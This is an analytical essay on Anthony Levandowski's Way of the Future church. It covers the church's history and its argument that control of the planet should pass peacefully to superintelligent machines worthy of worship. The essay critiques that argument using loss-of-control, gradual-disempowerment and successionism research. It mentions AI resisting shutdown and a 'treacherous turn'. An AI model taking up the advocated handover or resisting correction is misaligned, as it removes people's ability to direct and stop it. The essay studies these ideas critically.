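# Anthony Levandowski's Way of the Future: its beliefs about AI and its case for human-AI coexistence

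## What Way of the Future is and where its beliefs are written down

Way of the Future (WOTF) is a small religious nonprofit in California. Its founder, Anthony Levandowski, believes that machines will become smarter than people, that control of the planet should pass to them peacefully, and that such a machine will deserve to be called god. Levandowski is an engineer who helped start Google's self-driving car project (now the company Waymo) and later ran Uber's self-driving programme. He pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets from Google and was sentenced to 18 months in prison, but President Donald Trump pardoned him in January 2021 before he had served any time.

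Way of the Future has no finished scripture or creed. Its beliefs are spread across legal filings, a short website text from 2017 and Levandowski's interviews, and these sources do not match. The filings refer to a Godhead and worship but offer almost no argument, while the website text presents the arguments without mentioning a god.

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. The singularity is defined more loosely. Gizmodo describes it as the point at which an AI starts improving itself and rapidly passes human intelligence, while the University of Chicago Divinity School's *Deus ex Machina* defines it as the point at which machine intelligence exceeds our ability to understand it, but calls the definition cloudy. Levandowski prefers his own term, the Transition. Gizmodo treats this as a new name for the singularity, but on the WOTF website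 "transition" means a change in who is in charge of the planet. These are different events, because a machine could pass human intelligence without anyone giving it control.

Researchers who worry about such machines use "alignment" to mean the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend or value, and "loss of control" to mean a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop those systems. WOTF's website uses neither term, but it touches on both ideas when it recommends teaching a gifted child right from wrong rather than locking the child up.

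### History and money

Levandowski incorporated WOTF in September 2015, while he still worked at Google, and made himself its president and chief executive. Hackett (2017), in *The Self-Driving Car Engineer Uber Fired After Google Sued Worships AI*, reports these details from California state filings. The press did not notice for two years. During that time, Levandowski left Google and co-founded Otto, a self-driving truck company that Uber bought in 2016. Waymo sued Uber in February 2017, alleging that he had taken its trade secrets, and Uber fired him in May.

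Also in May 2017, papers filed with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, named Levandowski as "dean" of the new religion. Charisma News, a Christian outlet unsympathetic to the project, quotes at length from the account of these papers in Wired magazine. Hackett wrote in September 2017 that WOTF had not yet applied for tax exemption, but the May papers suggest that this was wrong.

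Wired found the state filings in September 2017, and other outlets followed within a day or so. Solon (2017), in *Deus ex machina*, asked the group for more information and got no reply. Levandowski then gave Wired a three-hour interview, which the magazine published in November. By then he had plans for a gospel called "The Manual", public worship ceremonies and probably a building, according to Business Insider's *Ex-Google executive Anthony Levandowski is founding a church where people worship*. In its IRS papers, the group promised workshops and educational programmes around the San Francisco Bay Area, starting that year.

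Very little of this seems to have happened. According to Graziosi's *Alexander Levandowski* (2021; the headline has his first name wrong), WOTF never had a physical location and did not appear to hold regular meetings or rituals. Levandowski began closing the organisation in June 2020. It formally dissolved at the end of that year, according to Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021), and the news became public in February 2021.

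All the money, $175,172, went to the legal defence fund of the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation. That figure comes from a report by the technology site TechCrunch, excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthony Levandowski Closes His Church of AI*. The balance had hardly changed since 2017. Levandowski told TechCrunch that he wanted the funds to have an immediate effect and admired the NAACP fund's work on criminal justice reform. Graziosi noted that he did not explain why he was closing the church, though he had been thinking about it for some time and his views on AI had not changed.

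In November 2023, Levandowski announced on *AI IRL*, a Bloomberg series, that WOTF was back. Slashdot's *Anthony Levandowski Reboots Church of AI* (2023) carries Bloomberg's report, including his statement that the new congregation had "a couple thousand people". He gave this figure in an interview, and the outlets that repeated it added no count of their own. It could mean committed members or names on a mailing list.

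Levandowski still works on autonomous vehicles for a living. Atoms, a company run by Uber's former chief executive Travis Kalanick, bought his start-up Pronto in March 2026, and Levandowski now works for Atoms. Popa (2026), in *Uber put $100m into the company that hired Anthony Levandowski*, relays a Financial Times report that he is leading work on robotaxis. Atoms denies that it plans to enter that market.

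### The filings, the website and the interviews

Press accounts usually quote WOTF's two filings, which are worded differently. The 2015 articles of incorporation commit WOTF to "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". The organisation is to contribute to "the betterment of society" through understanding and worshipping the Godhead. The University of Chicago Divinity School essay points out that "realization" could mean either discovering a Godhead that already exists or building one.

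Way of the Future's 2017 tax papers strongly suggest that the Godhead is something to be built. They give the organization's purpose as "the realization, acceptance, and worship" of a Godhead that people develop through computer hardware and software, and the planned activities include funding research to help create it. The papers also describe working relationships with leaders of the AI industry and a membership drive aimed first at AI professionals and at laypeople interested in worship.

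The published extracts from these filings contain no reasons for believing or doing any of this, and nothing about who should run the planet. They are also legal documents, and someone asking the tax authority to recognise a religion has an obvious motive for using religious words, so it would be unwise to base an account of WOTF's doctrine on the word "Godhead" alone.

The website is a better source for the doctrine. In 2017 a forum user pasted what seems to be the site's full statement of beliefs into a discussion thread, and there is good reason to trust the copy. Graziosi quotes the passage about the gifted child, and Charisma News quotes the paragraphs on science, progress and superintelligence, both with the same wording apart from tiny corrections. The opening line also appears in a post by Deleted member 30996 in *Ex-Google exec is starting his own A.I. church*, a thread on a forum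 for users of the FreeBSD operating system.

That opening line gives WOTF's purpose as a "peaceful and respectful transition" of who is in charge, from people to "people + 'machines'". The rest of the text is mostly a list of beliefs, in a chatty style with a good many scare quotes:

- Intelligence is not rooted in biology. People will eventually recreate it without biology and then scale it past biological limits, such as the slowness with which brains copy and communicate data.
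- Science is the test of what exists. There are no supernatural powers, and extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence.
- Progress is good. Once something works, people can keep improving it, and bigger changes need bigger justifications.
- Superintelligence is inevitable, and people should not want to stop it.
- Machines should have rights when they show signs of intelligence, as animals do. The text concedes that nobody has yet defined those signs.
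- Everyone can help, without programming skills or donations.
- It may be important for machines to see who is friendly to their cause, so WOTF will keep a record of who has helped, and for how long.
- All this might take a very long time, so readers should "please go back to work and create amazing things".

The page never uses the words "god" or "worship". The most religious thing about it is the site's address, which ended in ".church". A reader who hadn't seen the filings might well take WOTF for an advocacy group with a strong position on machine rights. The belief about science also fits awkwardly with the filings' reference to a Godhead, since a group that rejects the supernatural can have a Godhead only in some reduced sense of the word.

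Levandowski explained in the Wired interview how AI could be a god. He said that what people are going to create "will effectively be a god", though not the kind that makes lightning or causes hurricanes, because he could think of no other name for something a billion times smarter than the smartest person. On this account, the Godhead in the filings and the superintelligence on the website are the same thing. He hoped the machine would see people as its "beloved elders", which is close to the website's phrase "a beloved elder who created it". He also argued for a friendly handover more bluntly than the website does, asking whether people would rather be pets or livestock.

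The connection between worship and the list of beliefs therefore depends on what Levandowski told a journalist. There is no sign that he ever wrote the Manual, which might have made the connection official. Without that text, it is safest to take WOTF's arguments from the website, use the interviews to interpret them, and treat the filings as evidence of how the organisation presented itself to the authorities.

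### Did the message change?

The 2017 copy of the beliefs on WOTF's website does not contain the word "god". Yet Dixon wrote in June 2019, in *True Believer Loses Faith in Fully Self-Driving Cars*, that the website "no longer" mentioned "god". Dixon took this as one sign of a wider change of heart, along with Levandowski's decision at Pronto to build systems that kept a human driver in the vehicle. The word may have been on another page that Levandowski later removed, but more likely the site never used it much and Dixon was comparing the website with the filings. Levandowski could also doubt that driverless cars were close and still expect superintelligence eventually, especially since WOTF had already warned on its website that it might take a very long time.

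The 2023 relaunch is a clearer case of change. In 2017, WOTF planned to recruit AI professionals and would-be worshippers first, and to prepare people for machines that would take charge. In 2023, Levandowski presented it as a way for ordinary people to understand AI and influence those building it. "How does a person in rural America relate to this?" he asked. "What does this mean for their job?" WOTF would let such people "understand and participate and shape the public discourse" about how technology "should be built to improve you". Religion Watch's *On/File* (2023), a record of new religious groups from Baylor University, covered this restated purpose in its entry on the revival.

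Levandowski still used religious language. Business Insider's *Former Google engineer and Trump pardonee Anthony Levandowski relaunches his AI church* (2023) quotes him on the creation of things that can "see everything, be everywhere, know everything", and that might guide people in a way "you would call God". This is arguably a larger claim than the 2017 one, which only required the machine to be much smarter than anyone. He also still wanted to use the word "church", because he expects AI to fulfil many of the hopes people place in religion, according to DailyAI's *Levandowski relaunches his "Way of the Future" AI church* (2023).

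Levandowski did not publish a new list of beliefs, and searches of the web and the news up to December 2026 found no statement of doctrine later than the relaunch interview. In the remarks that reporters quoted, he neither repeated nor withdrew the earlier positions on control, rights and the record of helpers. The 2017 website text is still the fullest statement of the organisation's beliefs, but it is unclear how much of it the present organisation would endorse.

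### Joke, tax device or sincere belief?

Many people have suspected that Way of the Future was a parody, a tax arrangement or a distraction. Gizmodo's writer wondered whether Levandowski was using it to avoid talking about the lawsuit while keeping his name associated with AI, and joked that it could support an insanity plea.

The dates are evidence against the lawsuit theory. Levandowski incorporated WOTF about seventeen months before Waymo sued, when he was a star engineer at Google with no public scandal. The theory better explains the publicity, since he gave his long interview in the middle of the case and refused to discuss the case in it. But it doesn't explain why he relaunched the church in 2023, nearly three years after the pardon. The dates are also evidence against the parody theory, because a parody needs an audience and this one would have had none for two years.

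Levandowski's own assurances are weaker evidence that he was sincere. He told Wired that making WOTF a church was no prank. At a 2018 event, transcribed in *AI vs the Brain* (Runfeldt and Levandowski, 2018), he introduced himself with a line about Google and then said, matter-of-factly, "I started a church based on AI". Someone keeping up a joke could have done both. A former colleague's account is more telling. This engineer, whom Wired quoted before the interview took place and Gizmodo quotes again, remembered Levandowski as having a "very weird motivation about robots taking over the world", in a military sense. The engineer is anonymous and plainly unfriendly, and the ambition described is much darker than a peaceful transition. Still, the account suggests that Levandowski was preoccupied with machines taking over before he had reporters to impress.

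The tax theory is the least plausible. According to Gizmodo, Levandowski was understood to have made hundreds of millions of dollars. Even if he made only $200 million, WOTF's entire funds were less than 0.1% of that. He said he would take no salary, and WOTF left the money almost untouched for years before giving all of it to an unrelated charity. Someone may have claimed a deduction for contributing the money, but WOTF would have been a very ineffective way to shelter a fortune.

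The unspent money also counts against WOTF, which had told the IRS that it would fund research and run workshops. An organisation doing either would be expected to spend more. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, calls WOTF perhaps the most formal attempt to organise a community around fear of an all-powerful artificial divinity. He responds to the objection that people who talk this way aren't serious by citing Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist who regards the resurrection of the dead and the singularity as the same thing. Cannon's case shows that such beliefs can be sincere, but not that Levandowski's are. WOTF was formal in that it had articles of incorporation, a dean and a bank balance, but it is hard to find evidence of a congregation between 2015 and 2020. The most likely explanation is that Levandowski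 meant what he said about machines but never put much work into the church.

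## The peaceful transfer of control from people to machines

WOTF never set out its case for a handover as a formal argument. The parts are scattered through the website text of 2017, and in order they run roughly like this:

1. Intelligence does not depend on biology, so people will eventually build it out of something else.
2. Once they have built it, they can tune it, manufacture it and scale it past human limits.
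3. Nobody can hold this back, because whoever develops it stands to gain a great deal in the short term.
4. As machines become smarter, they will come to be in charge.
5. Machines may take care of the planet in a way that people seem unable to.

WOTF concludes that people should prepare a peaceful handover and should not try to cage the machines.

The first two premises have held up well. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the companies building the most advanced AI signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, expects very rapid progress and thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months. WOTF was more cautious about dates. It warned on its website of a very long wait, although Levandowski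 also predicted that the Transition would start "before we go to Mars", as Brown reports in *Ex-Google Employee Says His A.I. Religion Will Start*. These two premises are only about ability, so they might hold even if machines lack much else that people have, such as feelings.

### Can anyone hold it back?

Levandowski told Wired that a computer smarter than a human was "guaranteed to happen", in an interview that Gizmodo quotes. The website gives two reasons for thinking so. The first is that people will be able to tune and scale artificial intelligence once they have it, which shows that superintelligence is possible but not that anyone will build it. The second, more serious reason is money.

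WOTF also blames the urge to stop AI on "21st century anthropomorphism" (it probably meant anthropocentrism), which it likens to the old belief that the sun goes round the earth. Even if WOTF were right about where the urge comes from, that has no bearing on whether AI can be stopped.

Events in 2026 partly tested the argument from money. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention had time to keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). In November, he proposed principles for legislation and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. StanislavKrym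 (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones.

So a leading company did give up some time in the race. This slightly weakens the argument from money, although restraint can also benefit a company. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices.

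However, the delay seems to have gained very little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or perhaps slightly more. Anthropic's research continues while the training run is delayed. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to study waiting periods, including the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. They found modest delays because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

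| Measure | What it postpones | Modelled delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
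| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The figures are highly uncertain, and they don't confirm each other because they all come from one model. But few people in this debate think Anthropic has slowed things much. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85.

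WOTF could fairly claim some support here. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable", though he runs a company that sells it. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* describe intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), even the AI Futures Project, which wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, accepts that people cannot prevent it altogether.

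But these limits apply to one company acting alone, and they don't show that collective restrictions are impossible. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so he argues for an immediate pause in AI research and an international deal. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted such a deal. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and restricts dangerous research, with verification because the parties do not trust each other.

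The US Congress is considering AI regulation too. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills, none of them law, that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The toughest, the SAFE AI Act, would also let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once.

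WOTF's claim of inevitability is therefore roughly right for companies acting alone but unproven for governments acting together, since no binding agreement on AI has yet been tried and failed. The claim could also help make itself true, because people who might have backed a treaty will not bother if they think it is hopeless. Brown reports that WOTF also planned to run research projects and simulations and release the results as open source, which would have made the technology harder to hold back.

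### Does the smarter party take charge?

WOTF hardly argues for its premise that greater intelligence brings control. Its website mentions giving machines "a path for becoming in charge as they become smarter and smarter", and Levandowski told Wired that a superintelligence would be stronger than any chains people could put on it. His question about pets and livestock likewise assumes that people dominate other animals because they are cleverer.

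The comparison with animals is reasonable, but among people, the cleverer party is often not the one in control. Company owners, for example, employ engineers who are much better at engineering than they are. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In one of its examples, a delivery firm lets its driver decide how to drive the truck. The firm still controls what it cares about, because the parcels arrive on time, but this requires the driver's goals to fit well enough with its own.

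On this definition, a machine far smarter than people would take control from them if it had different goals and the power to pursue them. Alignment researchers are trying to influence whether it would have different goals. WOTF treats the matter as settled and presents only two options, confining the machine or putting it in charge. It doesn't discuss building a machine that shares people's goals, or waiting until someone knows how to, although the website's remark about teaching a gifted child right from wrong comes close.

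People can also lose control to machines that are no smarter than they are. Chin and colleagues describe how Starbucks Korea launched a promotion in May 2026, on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many took as mocking the country's democracy movement. The company's investigation reportedly traced the slogan to a generative AI tool. Seven people took part in the four-stage approval process, and some signed off without opening the attachments.

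WOTF may well be right that a superintelligence would know better than people how to look after the planet, but it would also need a reason to do so. WOTF doesn't explain in the text where that reason would come from. The human record is better than WOTF suggests, too. Chin and colleagues cite the ozone layer, which is gradually recovering after people noticed that certain industrial gases were thinning it and agreed to ban them. Governments had to prohibit a commercial product, which is the kind of restraint that WOTF thinks economic incentives rule out for AI. And if people do need a machine's help with the climate, they could ask for its advice without giving it control of the planet.

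### From "it will happen" to "we should welcome it"

Even if all of this is wrong and superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does, it would not follow that people should be glad. Earthquakes are inevitable in California, and Californians respond by reinforcing their buildings. Inevitability is a good reason to prepare, but the right way to prepare depends on whether what is coming is good or bad.

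WOTF's website states that there are no ways to stop superintelligence and adds "(nor should we want to)". Support for this second claim has to come from elsewhere in the text, mainly from the belief in progress, which includes a rule that people switch to something better when they see it. WOTF also holds that bigger changes need bigger justifications. By that rule, a change in who runs the planet should have the longest justification on the page, but WOTF gives only one clause about taking care of the planet and an appeal to be optimistic.

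The rule about switching to better things also assumes that people can see the new thing working first and go back if it disappoints. Chin and colleagues make a similar recommendation to organisations that adopt AI, which is to promote the system gradually and demote it when it starts doing worse than whatever it replaced. They suggest that humanity should be similarly slow to change its goals, and their historical example is a religion. By the account they follow, Christianity grew in third-century Rome after Christians nursed plague victims whom pagans had left for dead, so that people could see the benefits for themselves. Levandowski proposed the reverse order, telling Wired that "the idea needs to spread before the technology." People would accept the machine's authority before they had seen how it used that authority, and they might then be unable to demote it.

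It is also unclear who would hand over control of the planet, since humanity has no central authority that could do so. In practice, whoever built the machine would decide, which is presumably why Elon Musk reacted so badly. Brown reports that Musk cited the project as evidence that Levandowski "should absolutely not be allowed to develop digital superintelligence".

### What "people + 'machines'" means

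Journalists have read the website's phrase "people + 'machines'" in incompatible ways. Brown takes it to mean symbiosis between people and machines, while Eternity News' *One robot to rule us all* renders it as a transition "from people, to machines", without the plus sign.

The literal wording supports Brown's reading that control would be shared. On its website, Way of the Future also looks forward to machines that "integrate into society" and asks people to find a way of giving them rights, though a ruler would hardly need others to grant it rights. But the same paragraph mentions the machines' path to becoming in charge and the hope that they will treat people like a beloved elder. That hope could fit with machines taking control, since families respect their elders but often stop asking them to make decisions.

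In the 2017 interview, Levandowski favours machines replacing people in control. He hoped the machine would say "Humans should still have rights, even though I'm in charge", as quoted by Business Insider, which leaves the machine to grant those rights. The comparison of people to pets or farm animals also gives them no share in control. He added that because the machine will be smarter, "it will decide how it evolves", while people can decide only how they act around it.

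In 2023, Levandowski spoke of an AI that might guide people, and CathNews' *Former Google engineer's AI church* (2023) reports that he wanted to give more people a voice in how the technology is used. Both suggest that he had given up on machines being in charge, since people can ignore a guide. But his remarks are weak evidence of this because he was still describing something all-knowing.

The readings fit together best as stages, in which machines first join people in running things and then, "as they become smarter and smarter", take over. If so, the plus sign describes only the first stage. WOTF proposes nothing to keep control shared, such as a human veto or decisions reserved for people. Lasting shared control is at least imaginable. Chin and colleagues argue that humanity could retain control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems, and they suggest keeping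 AI in an advisory role for an organisation's larger goals. But this arrangement again depends on the machines' goals fitting with people's.

### Is WOTF an extreme form of successionism?

Many alignment researchers would accept part of WOTF's argument. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes an "extinction doctrine", whose adherents believe, as WOTF does, that humanity will lose control of superintelligence once someone develops it. Unlike WOTF, they expect this to lead to human extinction, the end of civilisation or, at the very least, permanent disempowerment. The mildest of these outcomes is close to what Levandowski hopes for, because people whom a machine respects and looks after as elders, but who have no say over it, are permanently disempowered.

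Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to take humanity's place. Chin and colleagues report that it has been gaining momentum. They distinguish relatively moderate successionists, who oppose human torment and destruction but are open to digital species replacing humanity as we know it, from people with "more extreme positions". They give Way of the Future as an example of the more extreme group, and their only evidence is the mission statement in the tax papers.

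The website text does not support this. WOTF never suggests there that humanity should end or that a digital species would be a better successor. It wants people to survive and be treated well, which is more than the moderate successionists insist on. Someone who read only the website would consider WOTF mildly successionist, if successionist at all.

Chin and colleagues have a better case if the measure is who sets humanity's goals, their main concern in that passage. Worshippers of a Godhead might well let it decide what people should aim for. The website also sets no condition for a machine to take charge other than being smarter. In that respect WOTF is less careful than a successionist who would ask what the successor was like. But being careless about conditions is a different fault from wanting people gone, and the ranking doesn't clearly distinguish the two.

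### How a peaceful handover could still go wrong

WOTF wants the process to be "amicable and not confrontational". Most discussion of losing control to AI has concerned takeovers by hostile or misaligned systems, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) gives reasons to doubt that a peaceful transition would be safe either. As Chin and colleagues summarise it, the paper argues that ordinary incentives could cause the economy, culture and the state to each drift away from what people want, without any machine attacking anyone, until humans are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

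The transfer might begin when a firm replaces some of its staff with AI because the AI is cheaper, and its competitors follow or go under. Wages would shrink as a share of the economy, so people would have less to spend and firms would have less reason to make what they want. The government would collect most of its taxes from companies that run on AI. It could do without the workers and officials whose cooperation it used to need, so it would have less reason to listen to them. Meanwhile, AI systems would write and select more of what people read, which would begin to change people's ideas about what to demand. Each step would be legal and sensible for whoever takes it, and would make the next one harder to refuse.

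Chin and colleagues collect some evidence that the early steps are real. In one set of trials, people who had practised fractions with an AI assistant solved 57% of test problems after losing it without warning, while people who had never had one solved 73%. In a field experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X, switching on the algorithmic feed shifted people's political attitudes, and the change persisted after they switched it off. These effects are small and far from the loss of a civilisation, but they suggest that people can lose skills and change their aims without any conflict with a machine.

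Gradual disempowerment would count as a success by WOTF's standard, because it would be peaceful and could even be respectful. But "peaceful" describes only how control changes hands, not how people fare afterwards. A peaceful transfer may also be worse in one way, since an open conflict would at least alert people to what they were losing. Chin and colleagues warn that the loss may be irreversible in extreme cases, and WOTF offers no way for people to take control back.

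### Would a contested handover be worse?

WOTF's best reply is that people might do even worse if they fought. Levandowski came close to making this argument in the Wired interview. He admitted that a friendly approach "may not work out", but said that if people were aggressive towards the machine, he did not expect it to be friendly "when the tables are turned". The alignment literature offers some support for this. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes one expert's warning that a machine pursuing its objectives could have an incentive to resist being turned off. If people waited until such a system ran the power grid and then tried to shut it down, they might start the conflict they feared.

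How strong the reply is depends on how certain the takeover is. Let *p* be the chance that machines will take charge even if people resist. Call the value of people keeping control *K*, the value of a peaceful handover *H* and the value of a contested one *C*, with *K* the best and *C* the worst. Yielding brings *H*. Resisting brings *K* with probability 1 − *p* and *C* with probability *p*. Yielding is then the better choice only if

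*p* > (*K* − *H*) / (*K* − *C*).

Levandowski sets *p* at 1, so he only has to show that a peaceful handover is better than a contested one, which is easy. If there is any doubt that a takeover is inevitable, he has to show much more. In an invented example, *K* is 100 and *C* is 0. If a peaceful handover is worth 60, people should yield once the chance of a takeover passes 40%. If it leads to the kind of disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe and is worth only 10, they should resist unless the chance is above 90%.

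The calculation also groups together kinds of resistance that carry different risks. Attacking a superintelligence that already exists would be reckless, and Levandowski is right to warn against it. Agreeing not to build one for ten years is much safer, because it lowers *p* while there is still no machine to fight. The remaining worry for WOTF's followers would be that a machine built later might hold the delay against the people who had argued for it.

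## Whether an AI's abilities could make it worthy of worship

A machine could run the planet without anyone worshipping it, just as people obey tax offices without revering them. Even if Way of the Future (WOTF) made a sound case for handing control to a machine, it would still need a separate argument that the machine is worthy of worship.

### What Levandowski means by a god

Levandowski's god, the machine "a billion times smarter than the smartest human", has no supernatural powers, but people can talk to it. TheBlaze's *Ex-Google exec on his artificial intelligence church* quotes the Wired interview in which he compared it with the gods of Christianity, Judaism and Islam. He said their followers look to something they cannot measure, see or control, but this time people will be able to "talk to God, literally, and know that it's listening". CathNews reports that in 2023 he described an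 all-knowing, ever-present AI that would "maybe help us and guide us", which is the closest either description comes to addressing whether the god is good.

A god of this kind fits the belief about science on WOTF's website. HillFaith's *Artificial Intelligence Church Founder Removes God From His Driver-less Cars Vision*, a post on a Christian blog for people who work in Congress, quotes that belief as "if you can't re-create/test something it doesn't exist". A machine that answers questions would pass this test once someone had built it. A ruler doesn't need supernatural power, though the post calls it interesting that a man who denies such power "still manages to find a supreme ruler".

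Taken literally, the rule would mean that nothing deserves worship, including a machine. Tests could show that a machine predicts the weather well, but it's hard to imagine one that would show it deserves worship. It is also odd that Levandowski contrasted the AI with gods people can't control, because in the same interview he imagined it telling people that it was in charge.

### From ability to worship

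Levandowski never wrote out an argument for worship. His question "what else are you going to call it?" is about a name, and Eternity News reports only that worship feels to him like the correct response. With the gaps filled in, the argument would go something like this:

1. People will build an AI with abilities far beyond their own.
2. Those abilities match the ones by which people recognise a god.
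3. Anything with those abilities merits worship.

The first step is plausible, though not certain. On the second, *ASI as the New God* (Uyar, 2024) compares the traditional attributes of gods with those of a superintelligence. It matches unlimited power with immense computing ability, omniscience with access to vast amounts of data, and omnipresence with the internet. Some of the matches are loose, such as creating the universe with creating virtual worlds. Uyar also says that a superintelligence would not inherently have moral authority, which many believers would consider one of a god's most important attributes.

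McArthur (2023) wrote in *AI Worship as a New Form of Religion* that even chatbots resemble gods, because they seem to know everything, create art in moments, feel no hunger or pain, offer guidance to anyone who asks and never die. He expected people to start worshipping them very soon. He calculated that if a billion people used chatbots and 0.05% of them became worshippers, the new religions would have roughly half a million members, about as many as Scientology.

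But Uyar and McArthur are predicting how people will react. They may well be right that some people will see a machine as a god. That wouldn't show that the machine deserves worship, however many people worshipped it.

### Awe, obedience, trust and worship

*The grounds of worship* (Bayne and Nagasawa, 2006) treats worship as a cluster of attitudes that includes awe, reverence, often love, and a sense that the thing worshipped is holy. Worshippers typically also believe that it is morally better than they are. People can easily use the word more loosely, to mean being very impressed. The table separates worship from three attitudes that people could have towards an AI without worshipping it.

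| Attitude | What it involves | What would justify it | Do steps 1 and 2 provide that? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awe | Wonder, mixed with fear, at something far greater than oneself | Great power or ability | Yes |
| Obedience | Doing what it commands | A right to command or, failing that, the power to punish | Only as a matter of prudence |
| Trust | Relying on its judgement | A good record on similar questions and no motive to deceive | Only where people can check |
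| Worship | Reverence and devotion, usually to something holy and morally better | Philosophers disagree | No |

Uyar gives a good example of trust on its own. People rely completely on a one-dollar calculator for arithmetic, without checking its answers, but they feel nothing for it and would not use it to decide whom to marry.

### Does ability merit worship?

Bayne and Nagasawa distinguish between worship being reasonable and worship being a duty. A visitor can agree that Michelangelo's *David* is worth admiring without having a duty to admire it. They accept that worshipping the God of traditional theism is reasonable, but they consider several possible grounds for a duty to worship and find none adequate. Most of these grounds apply even less well to Levandowski's god.

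Some theists hold that people owe God worship for having made them, but in this case people make the god. Brecka (2025) points out in *Creatures and creators* that if creatures owe their creators worship, a human-level AI might owe it to humanity. WOTF's hope that machines will treat people as beloved elders resembles this idea.

Another possible ground for worship is excellence. Bayne and Nagasawa imagine a being with more knowledge, power and presence than people have, which is very close to how Levandowski describes AI. They accept that these qualities might make worship reasonable, but not that they would give the being any right to demand it. They write that worshipping even God for power or knowledge "seems to smack of fascism". They think holiness is a more attractive ground, but WOTF can hardly appeal to it after ruling out whatever it cannot test.

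Another problem is that if excellence merits worship, two equally excellent beings would merit it equally, which is awkward for anyone who believes in one God. This case is hypothetical for theists, but AI companies do release competing models, and an AI worshipped for its abilities would lose its position when a more capable one was released. In TechNewsWorld's *The Rise of AI*, Brian Wilson, a historian of religion, warned of schisms between worshippers of different AIs.

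Perhaps people simply need to worship something. Levandowski's reason for keeping the word "church", that AI will meet religious hopes, points in this direction. Bayne and Nagasawa reply that such a need might show that people should worship something or other, but not what. (Worshipping a machine to win its favour is a different idea, closer to WOTF's record of helpers.)

Levandowski's best option is to claim only that worshipping an AI would be reasonable, not that it would be a duty. Bayne and Nagasawa quote the philosopher Robert Merrihew Adams, who calls admiration "the soul of worship", and people admire chess champions for ability alone.

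An AI could know everything, watch every street and answer any question, yet torment people because it enjoys doing so. It would fit the 2017 definition, and also the 2023 one unless its "maybe" is read as a promise. People would have good reason to fear it and probably to obey it, but little reason to revere or love it. Bayne and Nagasawa mention devil worshippers, who presumably don't consider the devil their moral superior, and wonder whether this is worship in the strict sense. Even if it is, worshipping a cruel being doesn't show that the being merits worship. The third step therefore fails as it stands, because it leaves out the being's character.

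### Might it also be morally wiser?

A defender of WOTF could reply that something so intelligent would probably understand right and wrong better than people do. This is a reasonable hope, since careful thinking has sometimes improved human morality. But it assumes that moral questions have better and worse answers, that general intelligence helps to find the better ones, and that a machine would act on them once it found them. Many alignment researchers doubt the last assumption. A con artist, for example, can know what would be kind and still not do it.

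People would also need some way to recognise the machine's wisdom. Uyar imagines a superintelligence that has ended a world war and then names a hundred people to kill tomorrow for the good of future generations. A devoted follower might say that it must have reasons beyond human understanding. Theists sometimes respond to the problem of evil by saying the same of God, a position called skeptical theism. In an essay published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the philosopher John Danaher compares this position with Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", the idea that a dangerous machine might behave well until it was strong enough to stop. Danaher argues that both ideas make it much harder to know things. The follower's defence would therefore be a serious problem for WOTF, because if killing a hundred people is no evidence against the machine's goodness, it is hard to see why curing a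 disease should be evidence for it.

Even an AI that people recognized as morally wiser than themselves might not be owed worship. Bayne and Nagasawa note that most people already know someone morally better than themselves, and few feel obliged to worship that person. People might instead try to follow that person's example.

### "A billion times smarter"

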